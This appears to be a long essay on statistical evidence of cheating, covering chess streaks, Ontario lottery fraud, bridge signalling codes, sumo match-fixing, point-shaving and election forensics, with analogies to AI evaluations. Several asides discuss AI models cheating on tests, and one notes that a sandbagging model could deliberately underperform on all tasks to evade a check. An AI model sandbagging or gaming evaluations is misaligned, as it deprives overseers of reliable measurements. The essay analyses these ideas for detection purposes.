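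A rate of cheating per game can't be converted into a rate per player without knowing how often each cheat cheats. Suppose 1,000 players each play 1,000 games, and cheating occurs in 100 of those million games, or 1 in 10,000. The share of players who cheat is 1 in 1,000 if one player cheated in all 100 games, but 1 in 10 if 100 players cheated once each. Each day in early 2025, Chess.com analysed about 20 million games and closed about 3,500 accounts, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. That is one closure for about every 5,700 games, but it doesn't show what share of players cheat.

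The same ambiguity affects AI tests. A cheating rate per transcript, such as Hamin and Edelman's, differs from both the share of models that ever cheat and the share of evaluations with a corrupted result.

### Choosing a streak from a long record

Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, took up the case without pay at the request of Chess.com's chief executive. His study starts from the enormous number of games Nakamura had played. The chance of 12 heads in 12 flips of a fair coin is 1 in 4,096. But 10,000 flips contain 833 separate blocks of 12, which already gives an 18.4% chance that at least one is all heads. Runs can also straddle two blocks, and when Rosenthal simulated 10,000 flips 1,000 times, 69.8% of the simulations contained 12 heads in a row.

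Nakamura played 57,421 games on Chess.com between January 2014 and July 2024. Rosenthal defined a streak as a run of games with no losses and at most one draw, and calculated the probability of each from the players' ratings. Among streaks of at least 25 games, ten were less probable than the disputed one. The least probable was a run of 41 games in March 2020, at 1 in 6,943. Rosenthal then simulated the whole career 10,000 times with the actual opponents. In 45% of the simulations, at least one streak was as improbable as the one from March 2020. The most unusual feature of the real record was that four streaks each had a probability of 1 in 2,437 or less, which happened in 12.3% of simulations.

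Kramnik objected that Rosenthal had mixed games played at different speeds, and later that the model used to judge Nakamura's games should not be fitted partly to those same games. Both objections are reasonable. Rosenthal repeated the analysis on three-minute games only, with a model fitted without Nakamura's games, and 54.8% of simulations then had a streak at least as improbable as the most extreme one in Nakamura's real record.

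Kramnik also asked why Magnus Carlsen, a stronger player, had so few long streaks. Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, and his opponents were rated 242 points below him on average, compared with 400 points for Nakamura's. When Nakamura won 116 games in a row in 2018, his opponents' average rating was 1,526, the level of a mid-level amateur.

Nakamura's defence was that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reply that this defence violates the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the evidence that data provide about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data, so the reason for stopping an experiment is irrelevant. If one person plans 100 coin flips, and another flips until bored and happens to stop at 100, the same sequence of results is the same evidence in both cases.

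They are right about stopping, but Kramnik chose which part of an existing record to discuss, which is a different matter. The likelihood principle applies to all the data an analyst has. Suppose somebody points to 12 heads in a row, out of 10,000 flips, as a sign that a coin has two heads. Those 12 flips alone favour that idea over a fair coin by 4,096 to 1, but a single tail among the other 9,988 refutes it. If the other flips are unavailable, the analyst has to allow for somebody having looked for heads, because that affects how likely the analyst was to see 12 in a row.

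A narrower accusation would be that Nakamura cheated in exactly these 46 games and no others. The rest of the record can't refute that, and on Maharaj and colleagues' numbers the streak favours it by 35 to 1. However, 3,500 games contain 3,455 overlapping stretches of 46, and nobody had a reason to suspect this one before seeing the results. The prior probability that he cheated in one such stretch must therefore be divided equally among all 3,455, and a factor of 35 offsets only a small part of that reduction. So the size of the record matters even to someone who strictly follows the likelihood principle, because it affects the base rate.

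Maharaj and colleagues are therefore right that Kramnik's small probability was not the probability of innocence, and Nakamura is right that the selection mattered. Selection has limits as a defence, though, because a streak with a probability of one in a billion would be startling even among 57,421 games.

An AI developer that runs many benchmarks on every release also builds up a long record of results. A reviewer who hears only about version 2 and the hacking test needs to ask how many other comparisons someone looked at first.

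Rosenthal was careful about what the study could establish. Cheating in every game would earn a player a very high rating, which would make winning streaks look normal, while cheating in every second game would prevent long streaks because the player would lose some of the honest games. Unsurprising streaks are therefore weak evidence about whether someone cheated. *Statistical scientist Jeffrey Rosenthal wades into the chess scandal that's making headlines* (Sasaki, 2025), an article from Rosenthal's own university, nevertheless summarised the result as "it was unlikely he'd cheated". This error is similar to the prosecutor's fallacy, except that it favours the accused. Examining the moves themselves is a more direct way to detect the use of a chess program. In July 2026, FIDE banned Kramnik over public accusations against other players, without ruling on whether Kramnik's methods were sound.

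### The Ontario lottery retailers

An excess of wins did point to wrongdoing in Ontario. In 2001 Bob Edmonds, an elderly man, took his lottery tickets to a convenience store to be checked. The clerk did not tell him that one had won $250,000, and later claimed the prize. Edmonds fought for years to get the money. In 2006 journalists at the Canadian broadcaster CBC wondered whether there were more such cases and asked Rosenthal to look at the numbers.

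Rosenthal (2014) recounts in *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal* that the province recorded 5,713 prizes of $50,000 or more between 1999 and 2006, and that people who worked in shops that sold tickets won about 200 of them. To estimate how many they would have won honestly, Rosenthal used an upper estimate of 60,000 sellers among 8.9 million adults. A survey suggested that sellers spent at most about 1.5 times as much on tickets as the average adult.

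5,713 × (60,000 × 1.5) / 8,900,000 ≈ 57

If sellers should have been expected to win 57 prizes, the chance of their winning 200 or more is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion. Rosenthal notes that reporters sometimes left out that condition. The calculation is more convincing because the result remains very unlikely even under assumptions more favorable to the sellers. The lottery corporation's largest figures, 101,000 sellers who spent 1.9 times the average, raise the expected number only to 123, and the chance of 200 or more wins is still less than one in 7 billion. For 200 honest wins to be the expected number, sellers would have had to spend between three and five times as much as other adults, depending on how many sellers there were.

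The statistics ruled out luck, but the conclusion that retailers were stealing prizes also depended on other facts, although Rosenthal writes that the statistics "had proved the existence of widespread lottery fraud". The count covered every major prize over seven years, so nobody had picked out a lucky stretch. The group under suspicion was defined by its access to customers' tickets, and the Edmonds case had shown how a theft worked. The excess was also largest where theft was easiest, in independent convenience stores, which made up about a fifth of retailers but accounted for 101 of 190 identified insider wins. In Nova Scotia, store owners had won 22 major prizes when about one was expected, and 18 of the winners owned independent convenience stores.

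The base rate was different too. Ontario's ombudsman found in *A Game of Trust* (Marin, 2007) that the corporation had long known how easily retailers could steal winning tickets. Its chief executive had replied "Sometimes you hold your nose" when an official raised concerns.

Direct evidence followed. The Ombudsman of Ontario's *Edited transcript of press conference by Ombudsman André Marin* (2007) describes five cases, worth about $15 million, in which retailers had lied about who they were or where they got their tickets. The California lottery sent an undercover investigator with fake winning tickets into shops. Most retailers were honest, but some said the tickets had not won and then tried to claim the prizes. A test like this can identify individual culprits, and if the shops are chosen at random, it also gives a base rate.

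The Ontario numbers had weaknesses. Marin's own statistician was frustrated by the corporation's poor records, and an expert hired by the corporation said that such firm conclusions were impossible. The numbers also couldn't establish that any particular retailer had cheated. Retailers had 200 wins when between 57 and 123 were expected, an excess of 77 to 143, so a retailer picked at random from the winners might well have bought the ticket honestly.

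An AI developer could use the same design if it suspected an insider of tampering. It would take every evaluation from several years and compare the scores the suspect could have altered with the rest. A consistent gap would deserve investigation even if no single score looked strange.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, testified to a congressional committee about the state's residents of Japanese descent. There had been no sabotage, which reassured some people. Warren called its absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he thought it suggested that saboteurs were waiting to strike together at a chosen moment. The government later forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes into camps. Warren, who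 later became chief justice of the United States, expressed regret for his part in this.

Sabotage would obviously have made Warren more suspicious. But if sabotage is evidence of a conspiracy, its absence has to be evidence against one, because the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is a weighted average of what it could become:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

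If one of the two possible results would raise the probability of H, the other must lower it, because the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the starting probability.

The two changes can differ greatly in size. Suppose the probability of a conspiracy was 10%, and the probability of sabotage within ten weeks was 30% with a conspiracy and 1% without one. Sabotage would have raised the probability of a conspiracy to 77%, while ten weeks without sabotage would have lowered it only to 7.3%. Warren was right that the absence of sabotage did not rule out a conspiracy, but it could not be evidence for one.

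A more careful version of Warren's argument is coherent. Suppose half of the possible conspiracies were patient and certain to have done nothing yet. After ten weeks without sabotage, the probability of a patient conspiracy rises from 5% to 5.2%, while the probability of any conspiracy falls. The rise is tiny, and anyone who relies on it has to accept that an act of sabotage would have been evidence against a patient conspiracy.

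Reviewers of AI systems can make the same mistake when a search finds nothing and they conclude that the culprit must have been skilled. Suppose the developer in the invented case searches the records of who changed the test's files. If 60% of tamperers would leave an unexplained change there, and 1% of untampered runs have one anyway, a clean record lowers the probability of tampering from 3.9% to 1.6%. If 5% of tamperers would leave one, a clean record lowers the probability only to 3.7%.

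## Evidence that fits a particular method of cheating

The reviewer's second premise is that tampering makes the result more probable. Nobody can say how probable a 21-point drop is if "somebody tampered", because the accusation doesn't specify a method. A saboteur could have lowered the score by 5 points or by 50, on any of the tasks. An accusation that names a method is easier to check because the method implies specific details.

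Suppose the reviewer suspects that somebody edited the grader to reject every flag containing an underscore, and 60 of the 200 tasks have such flags. Version 2 should then have failed all 60, and its transcripts should contain correct flags that the grader marked wrong. Version 2 failed 118 tasks. If underscores had nothing to do with failure, the chance that all 60 would be among those 118 would be about 3 in 10¹⁸. However, an accidental bug in how the grader reads underscores would produce the same pattern.

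### Fantoni, Nunes and the angle of a card

In bridge, two partners who can't see each other's cards play against another pair. Partners may signal through their choice of card, using agreements they disclose to their opponents, but not through gestures or how they lay a card on the table. In 2014 Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes played for Monaco in the European championships. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched the videos and noticed that they placed some opening leads (the first card a defender plays) vertically and others horizontally. She suspected that a vertical card meant the player held an ace, king or queen in that suit, and that a horizontal card meant the player held none of these.

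Boonstra and Meester (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, calculated how strongly the leads support this code. Of 85 leads, 45 were horizontal, and 83 matched the code. They assumed that a cheating pair follows the code 90% of the time, so the probability of the observed sequence under the code is

0.9⁸³ × 0.1² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

The innocent hypothesis is that the players placed each card horizontally with some fixed probability q, whatever they held. Boonstra and Meester treated every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and averaged over them:

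∫ q⁴⁵(1−q)⁴⁰ dq ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻²⁷

Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10²⁰, ten times the 4 × 10¹⁹ printed in the paper. The formula gives the printed figure for 82 matches, the count in the court record, so the authors may have mixed up the two counts. Both ratios are so large that the difference hardly matters.

The ratio is so large because each of the 83 matches nearly doubles it. A match has a probability of 0.9 under the code and about 0.5 under random placement. Each mismatch divides the ratio by about five.

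### The penalty for having many possible codes

Mevius found the code by looking at the leads, and anyone who searches long enough will find some rule that fits. Miguel Angel Canela, an expert for the players, presented a rival code that the defence had supplied. Under this code, a vertical card meant that Nunes held a king in the suit, or an ace and a four, or five cards without a jack, or only the card he led.

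Boonstra and Meester deal with this through the base rate. Let ψ be the prior probability that the pair cheated through card orientation, and M the number of codes they might have used. If all M codes are equally probable, then

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × (1/M) × ψ/(1−ψ)

Greg Lawler, an expert for the European Bridge League, allowed for up to a million codes. With M at one million and ψ at 1 in 10,000, the odds in favour of the alleged code over random placement are still about 40 billion to 1.

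The penalty can also cancel the evidence from a perfect fit. There are 2⁸⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁵, ways to assign an orientation to 85 leads, and one of them must match the record exactly. That assignment's likelihood ratio would be about 3 × 10²², but if every assignment counted as an equally probable code, M would be 2⁸⁵, and dividing by it would leave less than 1.

M must therefore include only codes that players might really use. Boonstra and Meester require a code to give a real advantage and to be practical at the table. A signal about the two of clubs would seldom help, and a code whose meaning changes with the deal number is needlessly hard to use. A statistician needs to know bridge to make these judgements.

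New data reduce the need for this penalty. In *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2018), the league submitted that Mevius had used six of the pair's 13 matches to develop and check the idea. The other seven contained 59 usable leads. All 27 vertical leads came with an ace, king or queen, and none of the 32 horizontal leads did. Boonstra and Meester's formula gives a ratio of about 6 × 10¹⁵ for these leads alone. Benchmark authors who plant markers in test data gain the same advantage, because they fix the pattern before anyone looks for it.

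### Why the court still overturned the bans

The league had banned the two from its events for five years and from playing together for life. In January 2018 a majority of the court's three arbitrators overturned the bans. They ruled that the league had failed to prove the code, but did not declare the players innocent.

One concern was that at least 15 leads lay at an angle between 20 and 70 degrees, and that some of the league's calculations left such cards out. Dropping awkward cases does inflate the match rate. But the league's expert, Nicholas Hammond, had also counted every lead by assigning it to the nearest category, and 104 of 112 still fitted. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2 × 10²¹. Even if all 15 diagonal cards counted as additional errors, the ratio would be roughly 9 million.

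The majority's other doubts are harder to settle with arithmetic. A bridge expert for the players had found some hands in which the signal would have been useless, and others in which the partner played as if no signal had been given. Two of the league's own experts said they might not know the whole code.

Boonstra and Meester compare this code only with random placement, and they note that there are other possibilities. The players might have used a different code that overlapped with this one, or placed strong cards differently out of unconscious habit. The rules forbid a *prearranged* method of communication, so the league had to prove more than that the placement wasn't random. Even an enormous likelihood ratio against random placement can't show whether the players prearranged a code or acted out of habit.

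The league also suggested that the players had occasionally broken the code to avoid detection. That is possible, but if investigators could excuse any number of mismatches, every record would fit the code. Boonstra and Meester avoid this by using a 10% error rate, which makes every mismatch count against the code.

### The Houston Astros' trash can

In 2017 the Houston Astros baseball team used a camera to read the opposing catcher's hand signals, which tell the pitcher what to throw. A player then banged on a trash can to warn the batter. A fan, Tony Adams, later logged the sounds for more than 8,200 pitches. Boonstra and Meester tested a simple code in which a bang meant any pitch other than a fastball, and silence meant a fastball.

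Two games against the New York Yankees had 85 bangs, and 201 of 267 pitches fitted the code. Boonstra and Meester allowed a 20% error rate, since the thieves could misread a signal and the pitcher could miss. To estimate how often bangs occur innocently, they used 22 home games from early in the season, when only 1.5% of pitches had bangs. They capped the innocent rate at 10%. They report a likelihood ratio of 3.4 × 10³⁰, but their average over rates from 0 to 10% leaves out a factor of ten, so the correct figure is 3.4 × 10²⁹.

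Most of that number reflects the unusual amount of noise rather than the code. Bangs accompanied 32% of the pitches, so a hypothesis that caps them at 10% fails however they were distributed. If the innocent rate could take any value, as in the bridge calculation, the ratio would be about 120 million, which measures how well the bangs tracked the pitches.

The timing of the bangs would add to the evidence of cheating, because almost all came in the few seconds between the catcher's signal and the pitch, as the alleged method requires. The investigators also had more direct evidence, including 68 witnesses and tens of thousands of emails and other messages.

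### Bobby Fischer's light squares

Former world chess champion Bobby Fischer repeatedly claimed that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had prearranged every game of their 1985 title match. His only concrete evidence was that White made 18 consecutive moves to light squares in the fourth game, starting on move 21, which he called "incredible".

Segal (2007), in *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy*, calculated that a run of at least 18 in that 63-move game would have a probability of about 1 in 11,000 if each move were equally likely to end on either colour. But when the run began, 33 of White's 43 legal moves led to light squares. When Segal used the share of legal moves leading to light squares at every turn, the probability rose to 0.0065, or about 1 in 154. Fischer would presumably have been just as struck by a run on dark squares, or by a run in any of the two players' 144 championship games.

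Segal also searched a database for long grandmaster games with similar pieces on the board. One of the 11 results contained a run of 46 moves on one colour. Fischer himself made 13 consecutive moves to dark squares in a 1957 game. The same calculation gave that run a probability of 0.0023, lower than the probability he found incredible.

Even a much rarer run of White moves to light squares would have been poor evidence that the game was fixed. People who fix a chess game have no reason to keep White's moves on them, and a script meant to look genuine should contain such runs about as often as genuine games do, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

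An accusation that names a channel of communication is still hard to test if it doesn't specify the code. At the 1978 world chess championship, Victor Korchnoi accused Karpov of receiving advice through the colour of the yogurts served to him during play. To test this, someone would have had to specify what each colour meant and then compare the colours of later yogurts with Karpov's moves.

### Comparing chess moves with an engine

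Kenneth Regan, who was also an expert witness for Fantoni and Nunes, developed the standard test of whether a player's moves came from a chess program (an "engine"). *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes how it works.

For each position i, Regan's model estimates the probability rᵢ that an honest player of a given skill would choose the engine's favourite move. This probability depends on how much better the engine rates that move than the alternatives. Almost any strong player will find a move when everything else loses, so matching the engine there means little. The model then compares the actual number of matches with the expected number:

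z = (matches − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1−rᵢ))

Suppose a player faces 200 positions and has a 50% chance of matching the engine's move in each. The expected number of matches is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so 130 matches give z = 4.2. The usual threshold for a flag is around 4. Under a normal distribution, an honest player scores above 4 about once in 32,000 tests, so 100,000 tests of honest players would produce about three flags.

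The z-score depends on the total number of matches, so it ignores which positions they came from. Turk and Polson, the second of whom also worked on the Nakamura analysis, try to recover this information from the order of play. Their main measure is

A = ½ Σ qₜ(cₜ₋₁ − cₜ₊₁)

where cₜ is the difficulty of the position at move t and qₜ is the quality of the move. A is positive if good moves tend to come just after difficult positions. Turk and Polson expect this pattern from a player who consults an engine when the game gets hard.

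Checking a player after every game gives officials many chances to make a false accusation. To limit this risk, Turk and Polson keep a running score that starts at 1. A game with a pattern so odd that only 1% of honest games match it multiplies the score by about 4.5, and a typical game multiplies it by about 0.64. Officials flag the player if the score reaches 100. For an honest player, the average multiplier is at most 1. The chance that an honest player's score ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, however often officials look, by Ville's inequality.

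That limit applies to each player, so monitoring 10,000 honest players could still produce up to 100 false flags. It also depends on an accurate record of how the player performs honestly. A player who has improved since that record was made could look suspicious.

All of Turk and Polson's results come from simulated games. In matches of 60 games, the method flagged none of the 400 honest players. It caught 98% of blatant cheats and 46% of moderate ones, but less than 3% of those who used only a little help. Over 40 games, it also caught 61% of a group of cheats whose z-scores were identical to those of honest players. But it was much worse than simple totals at detecting players who took a little help on every move.

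The simulation also favours the method. In the main experiment, an assisted player's moves improve one move *after* a difficult position, which is what A measures. A real cheat who consults an engine in a difficult position would play the good move in that same position, and the terms in A would roughly cancel. Another of the method's measures, based on the running count of engine matches, might still detect this, but only tests on real cheats could show how well.

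### Sumo wrestlers with seven wins

Sometimes the suspected method is a deal between competitors, which leaves no code to find. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) studied more than 32,000 bouts between elite Japanese sumo wrestlers from 1989 to 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. A wrestler who finishes with eight wins is certain to rise in the rankings, while one who finishes with seven drops. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for any other win. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins therefore gains much more by winning than an opponent who already has eight would lose by being beaten.

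If all wrestlers were equally good and the bouts were independent, 19.6% of records would have seven wins and 19.6% would have eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. On the last day, wrestlers who needed the eighth win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If all of these extra wins came from fixing, about half of such bouts were rigged.

Wrestlers who need a win may simply try harder, which would explain everything so far. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked for patterns that effort doesn't predict. When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had lost the earlier bout won unusually often, as if the earlier winner were repaying a favour. By the meeting after that, win rates were back to normal. Wrestlers who needed the eighth win also got it less often in the last year of their careers, when they had less time left to return a favour.

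The extra wins disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match-fixing. A wrestler who was just trying hard would have had no reason to stop. Training stables also seemed to trade favours, since wrestlers from certain pairs of stables did exceptionally well against each other when they needed the win.

None of these patterns shows that a particular bout was rigged, and someone could invent an innocent explanation for each. For example, wrestlers under public suspicion might have fought harder when their opponents needed to win. But fixing accounts for all the patterns, while explaining them by differences in effort requires a new assumption for almost every one. Together, they make a much stronger case for fixing than the surplus of eighth wins alone.

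### Point-shaving in college basketball

In American college basketball, gamblers often bet on whether the favourite will win by more than a margin called the point spread. A bribed player can help them by making sure the favourite wins by less, which is called point-shaving. It is hard to see on the court. Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006) quotes a player named Smith who did it by easing off in defence, because wild passes and terrible shots are "the things everybody looks for".

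Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, looked for signs of the practice in the results of 44,120 games. Sports Illustrated reported that favourites overall beat the spread 50.01% of the time, but those favoured by 12 points or more did so only 48.37% of the time. Heavy favourites can shave points with little risk of losing the game. Wolfers assumed that, without corruption, winning margins would be symmetric around the point spread, and estimated from the asymmetry that about 6% of games with a strong favourite involved point-shaving.

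This accusation was about a specific method of cheating, and a detail expected from that method appeared in the data. But Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, found similar patterns in games with no betting line, where players had no spread to shave points against. They concluded that teams' efforts to maximise their chance of winning explained the results better than point shaving did.

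Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*, worked out how honest play could have this effect. A team that is far ahead benefits from using up time before each shot, since fewer shots leave the opponent less chance to catch up. This slows its scoring, so big leads grow less than they otherwise would. The trailing team wants to hurry, but hurrying sacrifices more points than stalling, so it adjusts less. The two adjustments don't cancel out, and the distribution of heavy favourites' winning margins becomes lopsided.

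Gregory estimated the model from the first halves of real games and used it to simulate second halves in which both teams only wanted to win. When applied to these simulated games, Wolfers' test still indicated point-shaving, at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the original estimate. Wolfers had called the original result only "prima facie" evidence. Point-shaving does happen. In October 2025, the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2025) discussed an investigation that reportedly covers new allegations of it. But lopsided winning margins can't establish how common it is.

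The invented developer could copy Bernhardt and Heston's check by giving version 2 similar hacking tasks whose scores don't affect its release. If version 2 does just as badly on those, the wish for a release with light safeguards no longer explains the drop in its scores. The check works best against a person who altered a particular test. A sandbagging model may be unable to distinguish the scores that count from those that don't, and could deliberately underperform on both sets of tasks.

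## Election auditing: unusual numbers and checks of the record

In elections, as in college basketball, honest behaviour can leave the same pattern as cheating. Some people who dispute a result search the published totals for patterns that fraud would leave. Others check the totals against the ballots. Anyone with a spreadsheet can search the totals, but checking the ballots requires a securely stored paper record.

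### Digit tests

Benford's law describes how often each digit appears in many kinds of numbers. Suppose an investment of $100 doubles every year. It takes 12 months to grow from $100 to $200, about seven from $200 to $300, and less than two from $900 to $1,000. On a random date, its value is therefore most likely to begin with a 1. The law gives the probability that the first digit is d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

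Under Benford's law, 30.1% of figures start with a 1 and 4.6% start with a 9. Invented figures may not follow this pattern, so a deviation can suggest that someone has falsified a company's accounts.

Vote counts often deviate from Benford's law even without fraud. If every district has about 1,000 voters and two candidates are close, for example, most of their counts begin with a 4 or a 5. Supporters of digit tests therefore switched to the second digit, where the expected frequencies decline more gently, from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9, with a mean digit of 4.187.

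Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, object that nobody has explained why honest votes should have this mean, or why fraud should change it. They simulated fair elections and then moved an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner. When districts varied in size, the test flagged 57 of 170 honest counts and 68 of 170 fraudulent ones, so a flag was only 1.2 times as likely with fraud as without it. When all districts were the same size, the test flagged more honest counts (80 of 102) than fraudulent ones (72 of 102).

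Ukraine's 2004 presidential election provided real votes on which to check the second-digit test. In the November runoff, 1.1 million votes for Viktor Yanukovich appeared in the election commission's public count but not on the president's computers, which were receiving the same returns. The supreme court ordered a new runoff in December, which observers found largely clean. The second digits of the turnout figures averaged 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December, so the test wrongly identified the December vote as the more suspicious one.

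Mebane (2011), in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, defended second-digit tests but conceded the main point, that a second-digit mean different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Mebane writes that presidential votes in Los Angeles deviated strongly in 2000 and 2004, but that no reasonable person believes massive fraud there went unnoticed. Mebane attributes the deviations to voters' strategies and concludes that each election needs its own expected value.

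Mebane also argues that the simulations were bound to fail because they drew on normal distributions, which do not generally satisfy Benford's law. The Ukrainian figures came from whole counties, whereas Mebane applies the test to precincts. Both criticisms are fair, but neither covers Deckert and colleagues' other Ukrainian case. In the Donetsk region in 2007, officials moved 100,000 to 160,000 votes from Yanukovich's party to its Socialist allies, who were credited with only about 190,000 votes there. Most of the Socialist total was therefore fake, yet the party's precinct counts had a mean second digit of 4.08, which is closer to the 4.187 expected under Benford's law than the 3.66 for Yanukovich's party.

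Mebane's proposal also removes the test's main attraction, which was that it needed only the vote counts. The analyst now has to know how strategic voters would have behaved in an honest version of the election.

### Round percentages

Deckert and colleagues are more sympathetic to tests based on how people cheat. An official who has to deliver a target result and doesn't fear prosecution may write down a round number. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, looked for this in Russian election results and found too many high whole percentages. They write that widespread fraud is almost the only possible explanation.

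Polling stations can report whole-percentage turnouts without tampering. At a station with 100 registered voters, every possible turnout is a whole percentage, and at one with 1,000 voters, one in ten is. Analysts must therefore work out how many round results honest stations of the same sizes would report. Fatigue may also produce round results. After Russia's 2000 election, a member of Tatarstan's election commission admitted fraud but said that exhausted staff had also counted "in an expedient way".

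Tired officials should round low percentages as often as high ones, so an excess of round numbers among only the high percentages better fits officials trying to meet targets. Mebane reports peaks in the number of Russian precincts with turnout of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. Mebane and Kirill Kalinin found that the rounding was related to how much money regions received from Moscow, as it would be if governors used round figures to signal loyalty. This is stronger evidence than a digit test because it connects the anomaly to a method and a motive, but it can't establish how far the invented figures were from the real ones.

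### Turnout and the winner's share

Suppose 500 of a polling station's 1,000 registered voters turn out, and 250 vote for the national winner. If someone then stuffs the box with 200 ballots for that candidate, turnout rises from 50% to 70% and the candidate's share from 50% to 64%. Ballot stuffing should therefore produce stations where both figures are unusually high.

Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, plotted turnout against the winner's share of the vote for electoral units in 11 countries. In most countries, the units formed one compact cluster. In Russia and Uganda, the cluster stretched towards high turnout and a high winner's share, and a second cluster lay near 100% on both measures.

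They then simulated elections with two kinds of fraud. In "incremental" fraud, somebody shifts some ballots to the winner, and in "extreme" fraud, the winner gets nearly every possible vote. The simulations that best matched Russia's 2011 parliamentary election had incremental fraud in about 64% of units and extreme fraud in 3.3%. The figures were 39% and 2.1% for the 2012 presidential election, and both were zero for Switzerland.

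Honest voting can also produce unusual patterns in turnout and vote share. Canada had two clusters because French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians vote differently. Finland's cluster was spread in two directions, which Klimek and colleagues attribute to higher turnout caused by controversy over a populist party. Where a party mobilises its supporters well, turnout and the party's vote share rise together.

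The model includes no honest cause of such a smear, so it counts any smear as fraud. The 64% is therefore best read as the amount of incremental fraud needed if fraud caused the whole smear. Klimek and colleagues accept that differences within a country could affect this estimate, but they argue that such differences can't explain the cluster near 100%. In Russia in 2011, that cluster contained about 3,000 units, which together had more than two million voters.

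Other evidence supports their suspicion of such figures. After the Russian republic of Ingushetia reported 96.2% turnout in 2004, a dissident's website surveyed roughly 50,000 residents, who had to give their passport numbers. According to Deckert and colleagues, about half said they had not voted.

A clean result on the turnout test is less informative, because the test can detect only fraud that raises turnout in many places. Officials who move ballots from one party's pile to another's, as in Donetsk, leave turnout unchanged. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) found signs of ballot stuffing in Turkey's 2018 vote but no significant ones in 2023.

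Few researchers can compare such tests with direct evidence. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) did so for municipal elections in which observers had recorded evidence at every polling station. Some observers had noted the order in which officials counted the votes, which can reveal a wad of stuffed ballots as a long run for one candidate. The statistical results largely matched the observers' evidence, though exposing fraud that officials had tried to disguise could take several tests.

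### Claims about the 2020 US election

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election, Texas cited an expert report by Charles Cicchetti to claim in court that Joe Biden had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of winning honestly. In *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021) examined this and other widely shared claims.

Cicchetti never calculated Biden's chance of winning. The report took one state at a time and tested whether Biden could expect as many votes there as Hillary Clinton could four years earlier. In Arizona, Biden won 49.4% of 3.33 million votes and Clinton 44.6% of 2.41 million. Dividing the difference in votes by its standard error gives

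z = (1,645,000 − 1,075,000) / √(832,000 + 595,000) ≈ 477

This is overwhelming evidence that the two elections differed, which nobody disputed. Eggers and colleagues applied the same test to states' results since 1960, and it rejected equality in 1,488 of 1,498 cases. A test that flags more than 99% of elections can't distinguish fraudulent ones from honest ones, however small the probabilities it produces.

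Another claim concerned 19 "bellwether" counties that had voted for the winner in every election from 1980 to 2016. Biden won only one of them. But many had voted heavily for Trump in 2016, and few counties anywhere changed sides. Using only the 2016 margins, Eggers and colleagues calculated that Biden could be expected to win 1.65 of the 19. Counties are called bellwethers because they voted for past winners, and they were better predictors of the winner than similar counties in only one election since 1996.

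A third claim came from a video about Michigan, where voters can tick one box for all of a party's candidates or choose candidates individually. Shiva Ayyadurai subtracted Trump's share of the one-box votes in each precinct from his share of the individual votes. The difference was lower where Trump's one-box share was higher, which Ayyadurai took as a sign that machines had switched votes. If X is the one-box share and Y the individual share, the slope in question is

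slope of (Y − X) on X = (slope of Y on X) − 1

Both shares are imperfect measures of Trump's support, so a precinct with an unusually high X will tend to have a less extreme Y. This makes the slope of Y on X less than 1, so the slope that alarmed Ayyadurai is negative even without fraud. That slope was also negative in 32 of 35 counties in Alabama's 2008 election, which nobody suspected of fraud.

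Other supposed anomalies did not exist. An anonymous analysis claimed that Biden did better than expected in counties that used Dominion voting machines. After allowing for Clinton's 2016 vote share, Eggers and colleagues found a difference of 0.2 points in Trump's favour, which was not statistically significant. The economist John Lott's claim about absentee ballots in Georgia and Pennsylvania depended on the arbitrary order in which his analysis listed pairs of counties, and an equally reasonable order reversed the result.

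Eggers and colleagues recommend asking first whether the alleged fact is true, and then whether it is anomalous. Even a real anomaly can have several explanations. They note that if Biden had done slightly better in counties that used Dominion voting machines, the cause could have been chance, some unmeasured difference between counties, or fraud for Trump on other companies' machines.

### Late votes in Bolivia

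In October 2019, Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, needed to win by ten points to avoid a runoff. On election night, with about 83% of the preliminary count complete, he led by 7.87 points. The electoral authority then published no updates for nearly 24 hours, and when it resumed, his lead was 10.15 points.

The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, expressed surprise at the "drastic and hard-to-explain change". Three weeks after the vote, its preliminary report pointed to a sudden jump in Morales's share when the count restarted. Morales agreed to hold new elections, but within hours the heads of the army and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico.

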